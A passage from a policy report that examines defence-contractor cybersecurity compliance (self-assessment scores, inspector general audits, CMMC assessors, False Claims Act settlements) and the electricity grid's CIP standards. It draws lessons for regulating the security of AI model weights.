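5. scanning for vulnerabilities
6. reviewing which events the firm logs
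7. alerts when logging fails
8. reviewing and analysing the logs
9. testing the response to an incident
10. maintaining a standard configuration for systems

The top item is partly a certificate problem. Etactics notes that a software update often invalidates a product's encryption certificate, so a firm that promptly fixes a flaw can fall out of compliance. The centre's official said the centre preferred updated systems and did not penalise a temporary lapse. The other items are harder to excuse, because a firm without two-factor login is exposed to stolen passwords, and a firm that doesn't review its logs may not notice an intruder for months.

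Contractors' self-reported scores have since improved. MeriTalk reports that a 2026 survey of 302 contractors by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, found an average score of 51, up from 33 a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of firms with high confidence in their scores fell from 89 to 65 percent. Cybersecurity Dive reports that only 1 percent considered themselves fully ready for a CMMC assessment. Firms may have become more realistic as outside assessments approached, in which case some of the older scores were even less reliable than they looked.

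### The inspector general's audits

The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's independent auditor, tested contractors' actual systems. Its main audit was the *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, but could assess only nine. The others had expired contracts, held no such information, or kept it on government systems. The auditors added a tenth contractor from an earlier audit. For one of the ten, which used government equipment, they examined only a security incident.

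That left nine contractors whose controls they checked, and all nine had deficiencies:

- At least seven did not fully enforce two-factor login, and seven allowed weak passwords.
- Six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities.
- Six did not protect CUI on removable media such as USB drives.
- Eight had weak rules for locking accounts after failed logins or inactivity.
- Three did not produce or review reports of activity on their systems.

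These figures show that basic failures were easy to find 18 months after the contractual deadline. The sample was not random and was too small to estimate a failure rate for the industry.

Contractors often gave ordinary explanations for not using two-factor login. A system administrator at one firm said it was a financial hardship for small businesses. Another firm considered it unnecessary because its building had strong physical security, which would not stop an attacker on the internet. A third turned it on during the audit, so the obstacle was probably inattention.

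The auditors were at least as critical of the Pentagon. Its contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance and did not always know which contracts involved CUI, so the department didn't know how much of its data the contractors held. In one incident, classified information sat unprotected on a commercial cloud service and a webmail server for almost two years.

Later audits found the same faults. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarises five audits, conducted between 2018 and 2023, of 29 contractors. Four of the five found that contractors did not enforce two-factor login or strong passwords, and four found that they did not identify or fix vulnerabilities in time. MeriTalk reports that in one of those audits, which covered ten universities and other research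 contractors, four of the ten had the password problem.

The five audits produced 116 recommendations on these weaknesses. Of these, 24 were still open in October 2023, some after four years. The DoD Office of Inspector General listed two from the 2019 audit as open in 2025.

### Checking the assessors

CMMC was meant to replace unreliable self-assessments with outside assessments, so the assessors need to be reliable. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations to Perform Cybersecurity* (2025) examined 11 of the 48 assessment firms that the Cyber AB had authorised by September 2023.

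The Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct on file for two of the 11, possibly because it lost the documents in a computer migration. For four, it had not verified that the person in charge of quality control held the required certificate. To check that a firm employed its certified staff, it asked for a business email address and accepted any address in the firm's usual format. The auditors pointed out that a former employee's address might still work.

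The auditors also watched government assessors inspect three candidate firms against the 110 requirements. The auditors concluded that two should have failed over a rule that firms must disable inactive accounts after a defined period. One candidate, which had only two employees, checked regularly for unused accounts but had never set the number of days. The assessors decided that it met the intent of the rule, but the auditors replied that the requirement doesn't depend on a firm's size.

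The auditors read the text correctly, but failing a two-person company over an unwritten number improves security very little. Their other objection is stronger. The second candidate's procedure covered individual accounts but not group accounts, which several people share. The assessors passed it because they regarded group accounts as prohibited anyway, although neither the standard nor Pentagon guidance prohibits them. Experienced government assessors and auditors therefore disagreed about a simple requirement. An AI regulator would face many more such disagreements, because the controls for weights are newer and leave more to judgement.

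The inspector general blamed the authorisation failures on the lack of a quality check on the Cyber AB's work and recommended that the Pentagon create one. Officials planned to rely instead on the Cyber AB's compliance with an international standard for accreditation bodies. Five of the ten recommendations were unresolved when the audit was published in January 2025.

### Enforcement through fraud law

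The government pursues false scores mainly through the False Claims Act, which prohibits knowingly submitting false claims for federal money. A contractor that loses in court can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Anyone with evidence of a false claim can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. In October 2021 the Justice Department began a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to apply the law to security failures.

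In a 2025 settlement with Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing equipment, the Justice Department took the position that it does not need to show that anyone stole data, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. This makes the False Claims Act more useful for preventing theft, since the government can act before any data is stolen.

In practice it acts slowly:

| Organisation | Settlement | Amount | Where the case came from | Time from fault to settlement |
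|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million | Former senior director of cybersecurity | More than 6 years |
| Penn State University | October 2024 | $1.25 million | Former chief information officer of a research laboratory | 6 years |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Head of security | 7 years |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Former director of engineering | 10 years |
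| Georgia Tech | September 2025 | $875,000 | Two former members of the cybersecurity team | Almost 5 years |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | Government assessment | 5 years |

The last column measures time from the earliest fault at issue, with two exceptions. For Aerojet Rocketdyne it starts at the whistleblower's 2015 suit, and for Georgia Tech it starts at the score the university reported in December 2020. Settlements often leave the facts in dispute, and although MORSECORP admitted wrongdoing, not every organisation did.

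The Georgia Tech case shows that a high self-reported score can be meaningless. The university reported a score of 98 for its whole campus. According to the Justice Department, it had no such campus-wide system, and the score described a fictitious environment. The department also alleged that a laboratory doing cybersecurity research for the Pentagon had run without antivirus software until December 2021.

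An accurate government assessment did not by itself stop LOGZONE from billing the Navy. The contractor gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021, but government assessors scored it at −170 in February 2024 (Sidley, 2026). The settlement covers claims for payment that LOGZONE submitted until March 2025, 13 months after the government knew the real score.

Two larger cases followed in 2026. In September, Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 (Justice Department, *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims*, 2026). In November, ILC Dover and its affiliate ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. Starks reports that the two ILC companies did not admit liability and that their parent company said it had already resolved the issues (*Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over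 allegedly failing to meet*, 2026). Whistleblowers began both cases (Smoak, *Honeywell Aerospace to Pay Over $2M to Resolve Whistleblower-Initiated False Claims Act*, 2026; Smoak, *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M to Settle Whistleblower-Originated*, 2026).

Most of these cases depended on an insider, often someone who worked in security. Insiders already know what an assessor might take months to find, and the law encourages them to report it by giving them a share of what the firm pays. Berich received $851,000 of MORSECORP's payment. At Swiss Automation, a machining company, a former quality-control manager received $65,000, about 15 percent of the settlement, according to Mondaq. But the government hears only about firms where someone is willing to risk their career. The law also applies only where the government is paying, so it would not cover an AI developer that misreported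 its security under a general mandate. A legislature would have to write a separate whistleblower provision for that.

The penalties are too small and too rare to make most firms comply. LOGZONE paid only about 30 percent more than the $388,600 that the SBA estimates a small firm may spend on compliance with a self-assessment. Raytheon's parent company takes in more than $8.4 million in an average hour. The assessment centre's results suggest that three-quarters of the 20,000 firms in the Pentagon's database, or roughly 15,000, fell short, yet there are only a handful of settlements a year. Many of those firms will have reported their gaps honestly, and the Act punishes deception, not weak security. For years a contractor could comply with NIST SP 800-171 by having a plan to implement the missing requirements, so an honest firm with a terrible score could keep its contract.

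The law can still hurt a firm that wants to sell itself, because a buyer can inherit the firm's liability. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes a 2025 settlement in which this happened to the buyer of a contractor's cybersecurity business. Buyers and investors now have a financial reason to check old scores, and can do so before the government does.

### What attackers actually did

Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 defence contractors reported 248 security incidents to the Pentagon, according to the inspector general's 2019 audit. The count includes lost laptops and accidental disclosures as well as hacking. The Pentagon keeps individual contractors' scores confidential, so outsiders can't test whether firms with higher scores suffered fewer thefts. The best public evidence is a few cases in which officials or journalists described the intrusion.

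The Washington Post reported the best known of these breaches on 8 June 2018. In January and February of that year, Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, including plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines, signals and sensor data, and part of the Navy's electronic warfare library. The Defense Secretary asked for the inspector general's audit on the day the Post published its report.

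Officials never explained publicly how the hackers got in, so outsiders cannot tell which requirement was missing or whether meeting it would have stopped them. But the theft began within weeks after the 31 December 2017 deadline for implementing NIST SP 800-171, so the contractor should already have complied. The contractor also kept the files on an unclassified network, although officials considered the collection as a whole highly sensitive. Full compliance would have given the files the protection designed for unclassified data. That may have been the wrong standard for files that a foreign navy wanted so badly, and an AI mandate that copied the contractor rules for model weights would repeat the mistake.

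In February 2022, the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA reported that Russian state hackers had for at least two years targeted contractors cleared to handle classified work. The hackers tried common passwords on many accounts, sent deceptive emails to collect logins, and exploited known software flaws that firms had not fixed. They stayed in some networks for six months or more, and took emails and documents about weapons development and export-controlled technology.

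The missing controls are easier to identify here. Two-factor login would have defeated most of the password guessing, and prompt updates would have closed the known flaws. Log reviews might have shortened the six-month intrusions. NIST SP 800-171 requires all three, and they are among the ten requirements that contractors most often failed. A firm that met them would probably have resisted these methods, but Russia might still have got in by other means. A state service uses easy methods while they work, but it can also exploit undisclosed flaws, bribe employees or compromise suppliers when a target is worth the effort.

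An October 2022 advisory from the same three agencies describes a more persistent attack on one defence company. Several hacking groups, probably including state-backed ones, had broken in. Some had access to the company's Microsoft Exchange email server by mid-January 2021, and investigators could not establish how they first got in. The intruders used a compromised administrator account to search mailboxes. In March they exploited four Exchange flaws, which Microsoft fixed that month, to install tools that would let them return later. From July to October they used custom software to copy out the remaining sensitive files.

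Installing updates quickly would have helped against the March attack but could not have prevented the January one. Two-factor login might have protected the administrator account, depending on how the intruders obtained it. The clearest failure was in detection, because the attackers had most of a year to work. A firm can meet the requirement to review its logs by having someone who has never seen a state intrusion check them once a week, but to catch this kind of attacker it needs people who actively search for one.

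### The extra requirements for state-level attackers

In February 2021, NIST published SP 800-172, the list of additional security requirements behind CMMC Level 3. According to GAO, it is for controlled unclassified information (CUI) that belongs to a critical programme or a high-value asset. NIST assumed that a skilled and persistent attacker will sometimes get in, so the requirements are meant to limit the damage and keep systems working during an attack, as well as to block entry.

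The Pentagon took 24 requirements from the list, including a round-the-clock security operations centre, a response team that can deploy within 24 hours, active searches for intruders inside the network, and a penetration test (a staged hacking attack) at least once a year. These address the weaknesses in the October 2022 case much more directly than another document would. The Pentagon left out 11 others, including a requirement that two people approve critical operations. That control matters more for a file as valuable as a model's weights, because it makes theft by a single insider harder.

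Level 3 also has stricter scoring. Each of the 24 requirements is worth one point, and a firm cannot begin the assessment until it has a perfect score of 110 at Level 2. Of the roughly 300 firms the government had assessed by 2022, about three-quarters would have been ineligible for Level 3.

When the Pentagon wrote the programme's rules, it expected only about 1 percent of the companies covered, or roughly 1,500, to need Level 3. Limiting an expensive standard to a few firms makes sense, but officials have to identify the right contracts, because a state-level attacker can target a supplier they overlooked. The inspector general found in 2019 that officials often didn't know which contracts involved sensitive data.

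## The electricity grid's security standards: scope, cost and pace of revision

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the mandatory security requirements for the North American high-voltage grid. They bind about 1,670 companies and public bodies in the United States, whether or not the government buys anything from them. In that respect, they are a closer legal model than CMMC for a general duty on AI developers. Regulators at first let utilities decide which of their equipment needed protection, and most of those surveyed reported that they owned nothing critical.

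### Who writes the standards

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario and left about 50 million people without power. The causes included overgrown trees and a software fault in a utility's alarm system, and investigators found no sign of an attack. The industry's reliability rules were voluntary at the time, and the blackout helped persuade Congress to make them binding.

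The Energy Policy Act of 2005 split responsibility for the grid's security standards between two organisations. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is the government agency that oversees the grid's reliability. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a nonprofit industry body that FERC certified to draft and enforce the standards. Under the U.S. Code, a standard takes effect when FERC approves it, and FERC must return any standard it rejects to NERC. FERC can order NERC to cover a particular subject but cannot write the standard's text.

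According to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) from IESO, which runs Ontario's grid, anyone with a legitimate interest may take part in drafting NERC's standards. Stakeholders must vote in favour of a standard before NERC's board can adopt it and send it to FERC. This process lets people who know the equipment draft the standards, which matters because a careless rule could itself cause an outage. It also means that the regulator receives a standard only after the companies that will have to obey it have voted on it.

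The first standards took effect almost five years after they were requested. ERCOT's *Cyber Standards Final Rule FERC Order 706* (2008), a presentation by the Texas grid operator, dates the original request to 2 May 2003, three months before the blackout. The industry approved eight standards in March 2006, NERC submitted them that August, and they took effect in April 2008. FERC ordered significant changes when it approved them, according to its *Cyber and Grid Security*. Sending them back for revision would have left the grid without any mandatory cybersecurity standards in the meantime.

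### From a rule to audit evidence

The rule on patches, the software updates that fix security flaws, illustrates how auditors check a CIP requirement. Under standard CIP-007, a utility must track the sources that release patches for its equipment. It must check at least every 35 days whether any new patches apply to its systems, as Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* (2026) sets out. It then has another 35 days to install an applicable patch or write a dated plan to limit the risk another way.

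Texas RE is one of six regional bodies that audit utilities on NERC's behalf. A utility cannot shop around for its auditor, as a defence contractor can. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) describes how an audit proceeds:

1. The utility submits its written patching procedure and fills in a spreadsheet of its covered devices, with details such as each one's impact rating and network address.
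2. The auditors pick a sample of devices from that spreadsheet, and often particular dates as well.
3. The utility supplies proof that it followed the procedure for those devices on those dates.

A utility might prove that it follows the patching rule with the spreadsheet its staff use to track patches. *CIP Evidence Request Tool Tips and Reminders* (2023), from ReliabilityFirst, another of the regional bodies, asks for the working file instead of a PDF copy. The evidence is due 30 business days before the auditors visit.

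This is a stricter check than a contractor's self-assessment, because the auditors choose the devices and dates, so a utility can't show them only its best month. But they mostly examine records. NERC's guide lists letterhead, structure, approvals and change history under "Quality of Evidence". Even a utility with perfect records can leave a known flaw open for 70 days if the patch came out just after its last check, or for longer if it writes a plan instead of installing the patch. A state-level attacker may need much less time to exploit the flaw.

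The auditors also choose their sample from a list that the utility compiled, so they are unlikely to examine a device that the utility left out. Utilities left many devices off their lists in the early years of the standards.

### The 2009 survey of critical assets

The first of the eight standards, CIP-002, required each utility to identify its critical assets, such as power plants and substations, using its own version of what FERC called a "risk-based assessment methodology". The utility then had to list its critical cyber assets, meaning the computer equipment essential to operating the critical assets. Most of the requirements in the other seven standards applied only to equipment on this list, so a utility that listed nothing had few further requirements to meet.

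In a letter, FERC (2009) recalled that when it approved the standards the year before, it had found that they gave companies "significant discretion" over what to protect. It had therefore told NERC to add outside review of the lists.

The results of that discretion became public on 7 April 2009, when NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, wrote to the industry about a survey covering the second half of 2008. *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009) reported that only 31 percent of responding companies had identified at least one critical asset, and 23 percent had identified a critical cyber asset.

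The overall figure did not surprise Assante, because most companies on NERC's register were small and owned nothing of high priority. The figures for owners of major equipment worried him more. Only 29 percent of power plant owners and operators and fewer than 63 percent of transmission owners had named a critical asset. NERC defined a critical asset broadly, as anything whose loss or degradation "would affect the reliability or operability" of the grid. Assante said NERC would examine whether so many companies could really own no such asset.

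He attributed this to utilities applying the wrong kind of engineering judgement. Engineers design the grid to survive the loss of its largest single component, and sometimes of several. By that reasoning, very few assets are critical, because the grid can do without any one of them. The method works for storms and equipment failures, which mostly strike at random. But an attacker on a network can hit many assets at once, for example by taking over every protective device in one or more substations. The attacker can also misuse equipment rather than switch it off, so planning for its loss is not enough.

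Assante also criticised how utilities had compiled their lists. They seemed to start by assuming that nothing was critical and then add assets one by one. He recommended what he called a "rule out" approach, in which utilities would treat every asset as critical until someone showed that it was not.

Utilities also had a financial reason to keep their lists short, because each item brought more work and a risk of penalties. NERC did not begin auditing the lists until July 2009. Assante did not accuse anyone of acting on this incentive, and the survey cannot show whether short lists resulted from self-interest or engineering habit. The survey is also a crude measure of coverage, because it counted companies that named at least one asset, not the share of the grid they protected. The 29 percent that did so may have owned most of the country's generating capacity. Even so, a regulator that had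 to ask companies what they considered critical could not tell how much of the grid its standards covered.

FERC called the results "of significant concern". In December, NERC's *CIP Compliance Process Bulletin* (2009) told utilities to re-examine their lists at once instead of waiting for the second version of the standards, due in April 2010. NERC would count compliance deadlines from the April date for any asset they added before then, so listing an asset early would not make its deadlines any earlier.

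A rule on model weights could repeat this mistake if it let each developer decide which of its systems are sensitive. Assante's alternative would apply fairly directly to weights. The rule would cover every machine and account at the company until the developer showed that the machine or account could not reach the weights.

### Fixed thresholds

NERC eventually replaced the utilities' own methods with fixed criteria, which have applied since 2016. The criteria sort the grid's computer systems into three groups by the damage their failure or misuse could do. High-impact systems are those at the largest control centres. Medium-impact systems include those that could disrupt 1,500 megawatts or more at a single power plant, and those at substations operating at 500 kilovolts or above. All other systems on the high-voltage grid are low impact.

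These criteria are much harder to manipulate, because an auditor can check a plant's output or a line's voltage without relying on the utility's opinion. They still need adjusting, and in March 2026 FERC approved CIP-002-8, which revises the definition of a control centre and, for some centres, the boundary between medium and low impact. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal rules, a centre receives points for the voltage of each transmission line it monitors, and the boundary is 6,000 points. FERC notes an exclusion for certain centres that mainly serve local customers.

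The biggest gap comes from the U.S. Code's *Electric reliability* section, which excludes "facilities used in the local distribution of electric energy" from its definition of the bulk-power system. The standards therefore cover the high-voltage network but not the local lines that deliver power to most homes and businesses, and NERC cannot change that by redrafting a standard.

Within the high-voltage grid, most systems are low impact and have far fewer requirements. FERC estimated that a new rule for high-impact systems, and for medium-impact systems reachable from outside, would affect only about 400 of the roughly 1,640 US organisations under the CIP standards in 2025, because the rest had neither kind of system.

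Sorting systems by size makes sense if failures happen one at a time, but an attacker could disrupt many small sites together, which brings back the problem Assante described. NERC acknowledged this in a 2022 review but has been slow to fix it. In March 2023 FERC approved controls on suppliers' remote access to low-impact systems (Morgan Lewis, *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems*, 2023).

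Three years later, FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) set out broader rules. Utilities will have to authenticate everyone who connects to these systems remotely, protect their login details in transit, and detect malicious traffic. But NERC's *CIP-003-11 Implementation Plan* (2024) does not require one of the controls until April 2029, more than six years after the review.

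Two members of the public told FERC that the new standard was too weak. Tammer Haddad objected to a "detection-only approach" that would let intruders stay in a system after an alarm. Michael Ravnitzky wanted deadlines for responding and barriers to stop intruders from moving between systems. FERC approved the standard without changes, replying that utilities must already have incident response plans for low-impact systems and that NERC was working on better guidance. The plans only partly address the objections, because the standard sets no time limit for dealing with a suspicious connection that has not yet disrupted anything.

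A threshold based on site size would make little sense for model weights, because a thief can use a copy taken from any site.

### Internal network monitoring, from 2023 to 2031

The history of one requirement shows how long it takes to update the standards. Until recently, they focused on a network's perimeter, the boundary between a utility's control systems and everything outside, and did not require utilities to monitor traffic inside it. An intruder who got past the boundary with a stolen password or through a trusted supplier could move from machine to machine with little chance of detection.

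In January 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write a standard for monitoring internal network traffic. NERC submitted CIP-015-1 in June 2024, and FERC approved it a year later. But FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) found that the standard only partly met the order because it left out systems outside the perimeter that control access, such as login servers and the computers that check door badges. An attacker who takes over a login server can enter the protected network as a trusted user, so FERC told NERC to add these systems within 12 months.

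FERC was partly responsible for the extra round because its 2023 order required monitoring of the "CIP-networked environment" without defining the term. NERC read the term narrowly, and both NERC and the utilities later asked what it meant.

Utility trade associations opposed the extension. They asked for a study of whether attackers were targeting these systems, and for a period in which NERC would not penalise violations. FERC refused the study because it considered the threat well established. Two of the three incidents in NERC's latest annual report had been attempts on access systems outside the perimeter. FERC declined to decide on the penalty-free period in advance.

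The second version, CIP-015-2, then won approval quickly. Stakeholders approved it in March 2026 with 87 percent in favor, and FERC approved it in August. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) gives the compliance dates.

| Date | Step | Time since FERC's order |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | FERC orders a monitoring standard | – |
| June 2024 | NERC submits CIP-015-1 | 1 year 5 months |
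| June 2025 | FERC approves it and orders an extension | 2 years 5 months |
| August 2026 | FERC approves CIP-015-2 | 3 years 7 months |
| October 2028 | Control centres must monitor traffic inside the perimeter | 5 years 8 months |
| October 2029 | Control centres must add their access systems | 6 years 8 months |
| October 2030 | Other medium-impact sites reachable from outside must monitor traffic inside the perimeter | 7 years 8 months |
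| October 2031 | Those sites must add their access systems | 8 years 8 months |

Writing and approving the first version took 29 months, and utilities then had another 39 before any of them had to comply. The industry's role in drafting therefore accounts for less than half the time to the first deadline. NERC's *Implementation Plan* gives practical reasons for the 39 months. Utilities may have to rearrange their networks, schedule outages to install equipment, and develop the capacity to analyse large amounts of traffic.

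Those reasons are credible for substations spread over several states, but the delay leaves many networks exposed. Dragos reports that only 46 percent of the industrial networks it assessed had adequate monitoring. The company sells such monitoring, and its clients may not be typical of utilities.

AI developers could probably install monitoring faster than utilities, because they have fewer sites and replace their equipment more often. They would still need rules that regulators can revise quickly. FERC ordered the grid's monitoring standard before OpenAI released GPT-4, and AI has changed considerably since then.

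### Virtual machines and cloud services

The early standards assumed that each computer system was a separate physical device. Modern data centres often run many virtual machines (software versions of a computer) on shared hardware. In July 2024, NERC submitted revisions to allow for this, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). FERC approved the package of 11 standards in March 2026, and Dragos gives July 2028 as the effective date.

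Several of the revised standards require a control only "per system capability", so a utility can skip it if its equipment cannot support it. Utilities previously had to apply for such exceptions. In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC raised concerns about letting them decide for themselves when the exception applies. The new rule should reduce paperwork, but FERC told NERC to keep overseeing how utilities use these exceptions, as T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid* reports. Without that oversight, utilities would regain some of the discretion they had before the fixed thresholds replaced their own methods.

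Cloud services are a harder problem because an audit starts from a list of devices, each with a location and a network address, and a utility may be unable to list machines that it rents from a cloud company and shares with other customers. NERC opened a project on third-party cloud services in 2023. In its January 2026 plan for future standards, NERC still listed cloud-managed infrastructure as a risk to address and set no fixed timetable, according to FERC. AI developers rent much of their computing power, so a rule on model weights would need to solve this problem from the start.

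### What compliance costs

FERC estimates that the CIP standards require 833,369 hours of paperwork a year, at a cost of about $64.4 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Cyber Shields for Power Grid Get Routine Three-Year Extension* (2026). That is equivalent to roughly 400 full-time jobs. The average cost is about $43,000 for each of the 1,492 organisations in the estimate, though a large utility will spend many times more than the owner of a single wind farm. The estimate excludes the cost of the security measures themselves.

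A common complaint about the CIP standards is that skilled staff spend their time documenting security instead of improving it. FERC's figures for the new low-impact rule give this some support. FERC expects a small company to spend about $19,000 implementing the rule and $14,938 on the related paperwork over three years, so paperwork would account for 44 percent of the cost.

FERC does not regard these sums as a significant burden, even for small companies. It also points out that companies may choose how to meet the standards and how to show that they have. But it acknowledges that auditors rely on a company's documentation to determine compliance, so a utility that cuts back on records risks failing its audit. Some of the documents are also useful outside the audit. The monitoring standard, for example, calls for a written baseline of normal network traffic, which an analyst needs to notice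 anything abnormal.

The trade associations argued more broadly against extending the monitoring standard. They said utilities lacked the money, equipment and staff, and that more monitoring tools would produce so many false alarms that employees would start ignoring them. FERC replied that the associations had offered no evidence that the extension would lead to costly and inefficient deployments, and that utilities could reduce false alarms by setting sensible alert thresholds.

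FERC was right that evidence was missing, but it provided little of its own. It estimated that the first version of the monitoring standard would cost each affected organisation about $29,000 a year. That figure covers only the time spent on documents, not the sensors or the analysts who would investigate alerts. A utility could write a good procedure for evaluating suspicious traffic and still lack the staff to carry it out.

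## Grid security enforcement and the record of attacks

Regulators learn of most CIP violations from the utilities that committed them. NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program Mid-Year* (2025) counts 863 possible violations of all the reliability standards, not just CIP, in the first half of 2025. Utilities found nearly 80 percent of them through their own checks. The regional bodies find others through scheduled audits and through spot checks, which cover only a few requirements and can happen at any time.

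NERC treats a high share of self-reports as a sign that utilities are good at catching their own mistakes. That is plausible, and the utilities compare well with the defence contractors, many of whom corrected their scores only after the government announced reviews. But the share does not show how many violations went unnoticed. Auditors visit rarely and examine samples, so self-reports would make up most of the total even if utilities missed many violations. The time utilities take to notice a violation is a more useful measure. For one security standard, CIP-003, the average fell from nine months in 2023 to less than one month, according to the *Oversight Trends Update* from WECC, the regional body for the western grid.

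Security rules produce far more violations than the rest of NERC's standards. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reports that five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025, while the most-violated operations and planning standard accounted for 89. The most-violated standards in the first half of the year cover routine work such as installing patches, recording changes to equipment and managing staff access. A utility does these things thousands of times a year, so it has many chances to make a mistake. Fewer than 10 percent of the violations that regulators processed in those six months posed a moderate or serious risk.

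### How regulators set penalties

Utilities pay no fine for most violations, because two streamlined procedures that FERC approved in 2012 and 2015 let them fix minor problems without penalty. In more serious cases, the regional body usually negotiates a settlement, and NERC files a notice of penalty with FERC, which can let it stand or review it.

NERC's guidelines base the initial penalty on the importance of the requirement and how severely the utility violated it. Repeated violations, long delays and management failings raise the penalty, while self-reporting and cooperation lower it. The legal maximum is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*, but actual fines are far below it.

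| Penalty | Year | What it covered | Equivalent at the 2026 maximum for a single violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2019 | 127 violations, reportedly by Duke Energy | 6.3 days |
| $2.7 million | 2018 | Grid data exposed online for 70 days, reportedly by Pacific Gas & Electric | 1.7 days |
| $775,000 | 2019 | Violations that the companies admitted | 12 hours |
| $115,000 | 2019 | A settlement in which the company neither admitted nor denied fault | Under 2 hours |

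The two smaller figures are examples rather than averages, and come from NERC's *Notice of Penalty* (2019) and NERC's *Spreadsheet Notice of Penalty Consolidated Spreadsheet* (2019). At the 2026 rate, the 70-day exposure alone could have led to a penalty of about $111 million. A daily maximum gives regulators leverage in negotiations, but utilities can see from past settlements that they are unlikely to pay close to it.

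### The $10 million settlement

NERC filed the settlement for the largest of these fines in January 2019 without naming the company. A week later, Sobczak and Behr (2019) reported in *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* that industry sources had identified the company as Duke Energy, which served more than seven million electricity customers. Duke declined to comment.

The 127 violations dated from 2015 to 2018 and involved physical and computer security. They included poor patching and careless handling of laptops and other portable devices that staff connected to protected systems. Steptoe's *As cyberattacks loom so does regulators increased scrutiny of utilities cybersecurity systems* quotes NERC's notice, which said many of the violations had "long durations, multiple instances of noncompliance, and repeated failures". NERC judged that together they posed a serious risk to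 the grid, although none caused an outage. It is unclear whether hackers ever got in.

NERC blamed management more than technology. Its 765-page file described a lack of accountability, confusion between departments, and a split between compliance and security staff. The company agreed to involve senior leaders, create a central department to oversee CIP compliance, and hold annual compliance drills.

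Duke had reported most of the violations itself, as the trade outlet CIO Dive notes. This is to its credit, but it also means that outside checks did not expose most of the failures, some of which had lasted years. The fine averaged about $79,000 per violation and equalled about 0.04 percent of the company's 2018 revenue of more than $24 billion. The reorganisation probably cost Duke more than the fine, and the publicity, which the regulators had tried to prevent, may also have hurt it more.

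### Why violators stay anonymous

NERC had withheld the names of CIP violators for years before the Duke case. Campaigners counted 256 FERC cases between July 2010 and September 2019 that involved almost 1,500 "unidentified registered entities", a total that must include many companies more than once. In Duke's case, the worry was that the company might find more gaps while still rebuilding its defences, and that naming it would direct attackers to them.

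Several campaign groups and private citizens asked FERC to name the company. FERC (2019) refused to let them intervene, because its rules allow outsiders to do so only after the penalised company appeals or FERC opens a review. The company had accepted the settlement, so nobody else could contest the secrecy.

Commissioner Richard Glick agreed with the refusal but argued that FERC should name companies responsible for numerous and significant violations, because managers would work harder to avoid public attention as well as a fine. He welcomed a proposal that FERC and NERC staff had published two days earlier, under which penalty notices would generally name the violator but omit details that could help an attacker.

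A year later the staff reversed the proposal. Under a September 2020 white paper, FERC keeps each CIP filing entirely confidential, and NERC no longer publishes even redacted versions (S&P Global, 2020). The staff cited the risk of disclosing any information about violations. Consumer advocates, state representatives and members of the public had asked for more openness.

The case for keeping violators' names secret is much weaker once the company has fixed the flaw, as the campaigner Michael Mabee has argued in a lawsuit over the names. Because NERC already publishes a register of the companies it regulates and their functions, the names of past violators would be of little use to an attacker, according to *5th Declaration of Michael Mabee* (Mabee, 2025). This is mostly right, though an attacker could still use a record of repeated failures to choose which company to try first.

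Naming violators could also discourage self-reports, which supply most of regulators' information. Delaying disclosure would address both concerns better than permanent secrecy does. NERC reports that utilities complete about 80 percent of their fixes within six months, so FERC could name serious violators after they fix the problem and withhold the names of those that reported themselves promptly. The same approach would suit AI developers, because their customers and investors would otherwise have no way to learn that a company had repeatedly left its model weights exposed.

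### What auditors found

FERC has run some audits of its own every year since 2016, in addition to those run by the regional bodies. *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) summarises the latest without naming the companies. FERC staff found that most of the security procedures they examined met the standards, but some violations and security risks remained.

The most consequential finding was that some companies had left small generators, such as those connected to local lines, out of the total that determines how strictly the standards apply to a control centre. A centre that controls at least 1,500 megawatts of generation counts as medium impact. One company operated more than 500 of these small generators, with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes, a unit close to megawatts. Someone who took over such a control centre could affect as much generation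 as someone who took over a large power plant, but the company might apply only the low-impact rules.

FERC's staff had published guidance on this calculation in 2017, but companies were still getting it wrong eight years later. Companies can therefore misapply even fixed thresholds, though an auditor can prove the mistake by adding up the capacity. FERC also told companies to check the work of outside firms that handle compliance for them and to consider the compliance risks of cloud services.

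The auditors interviewed staff, watched demonstrations, inspected sites and reviewed documents, but they did not stage attacks, so a good audit result is only weak evidence that a utility could stop an intruder.

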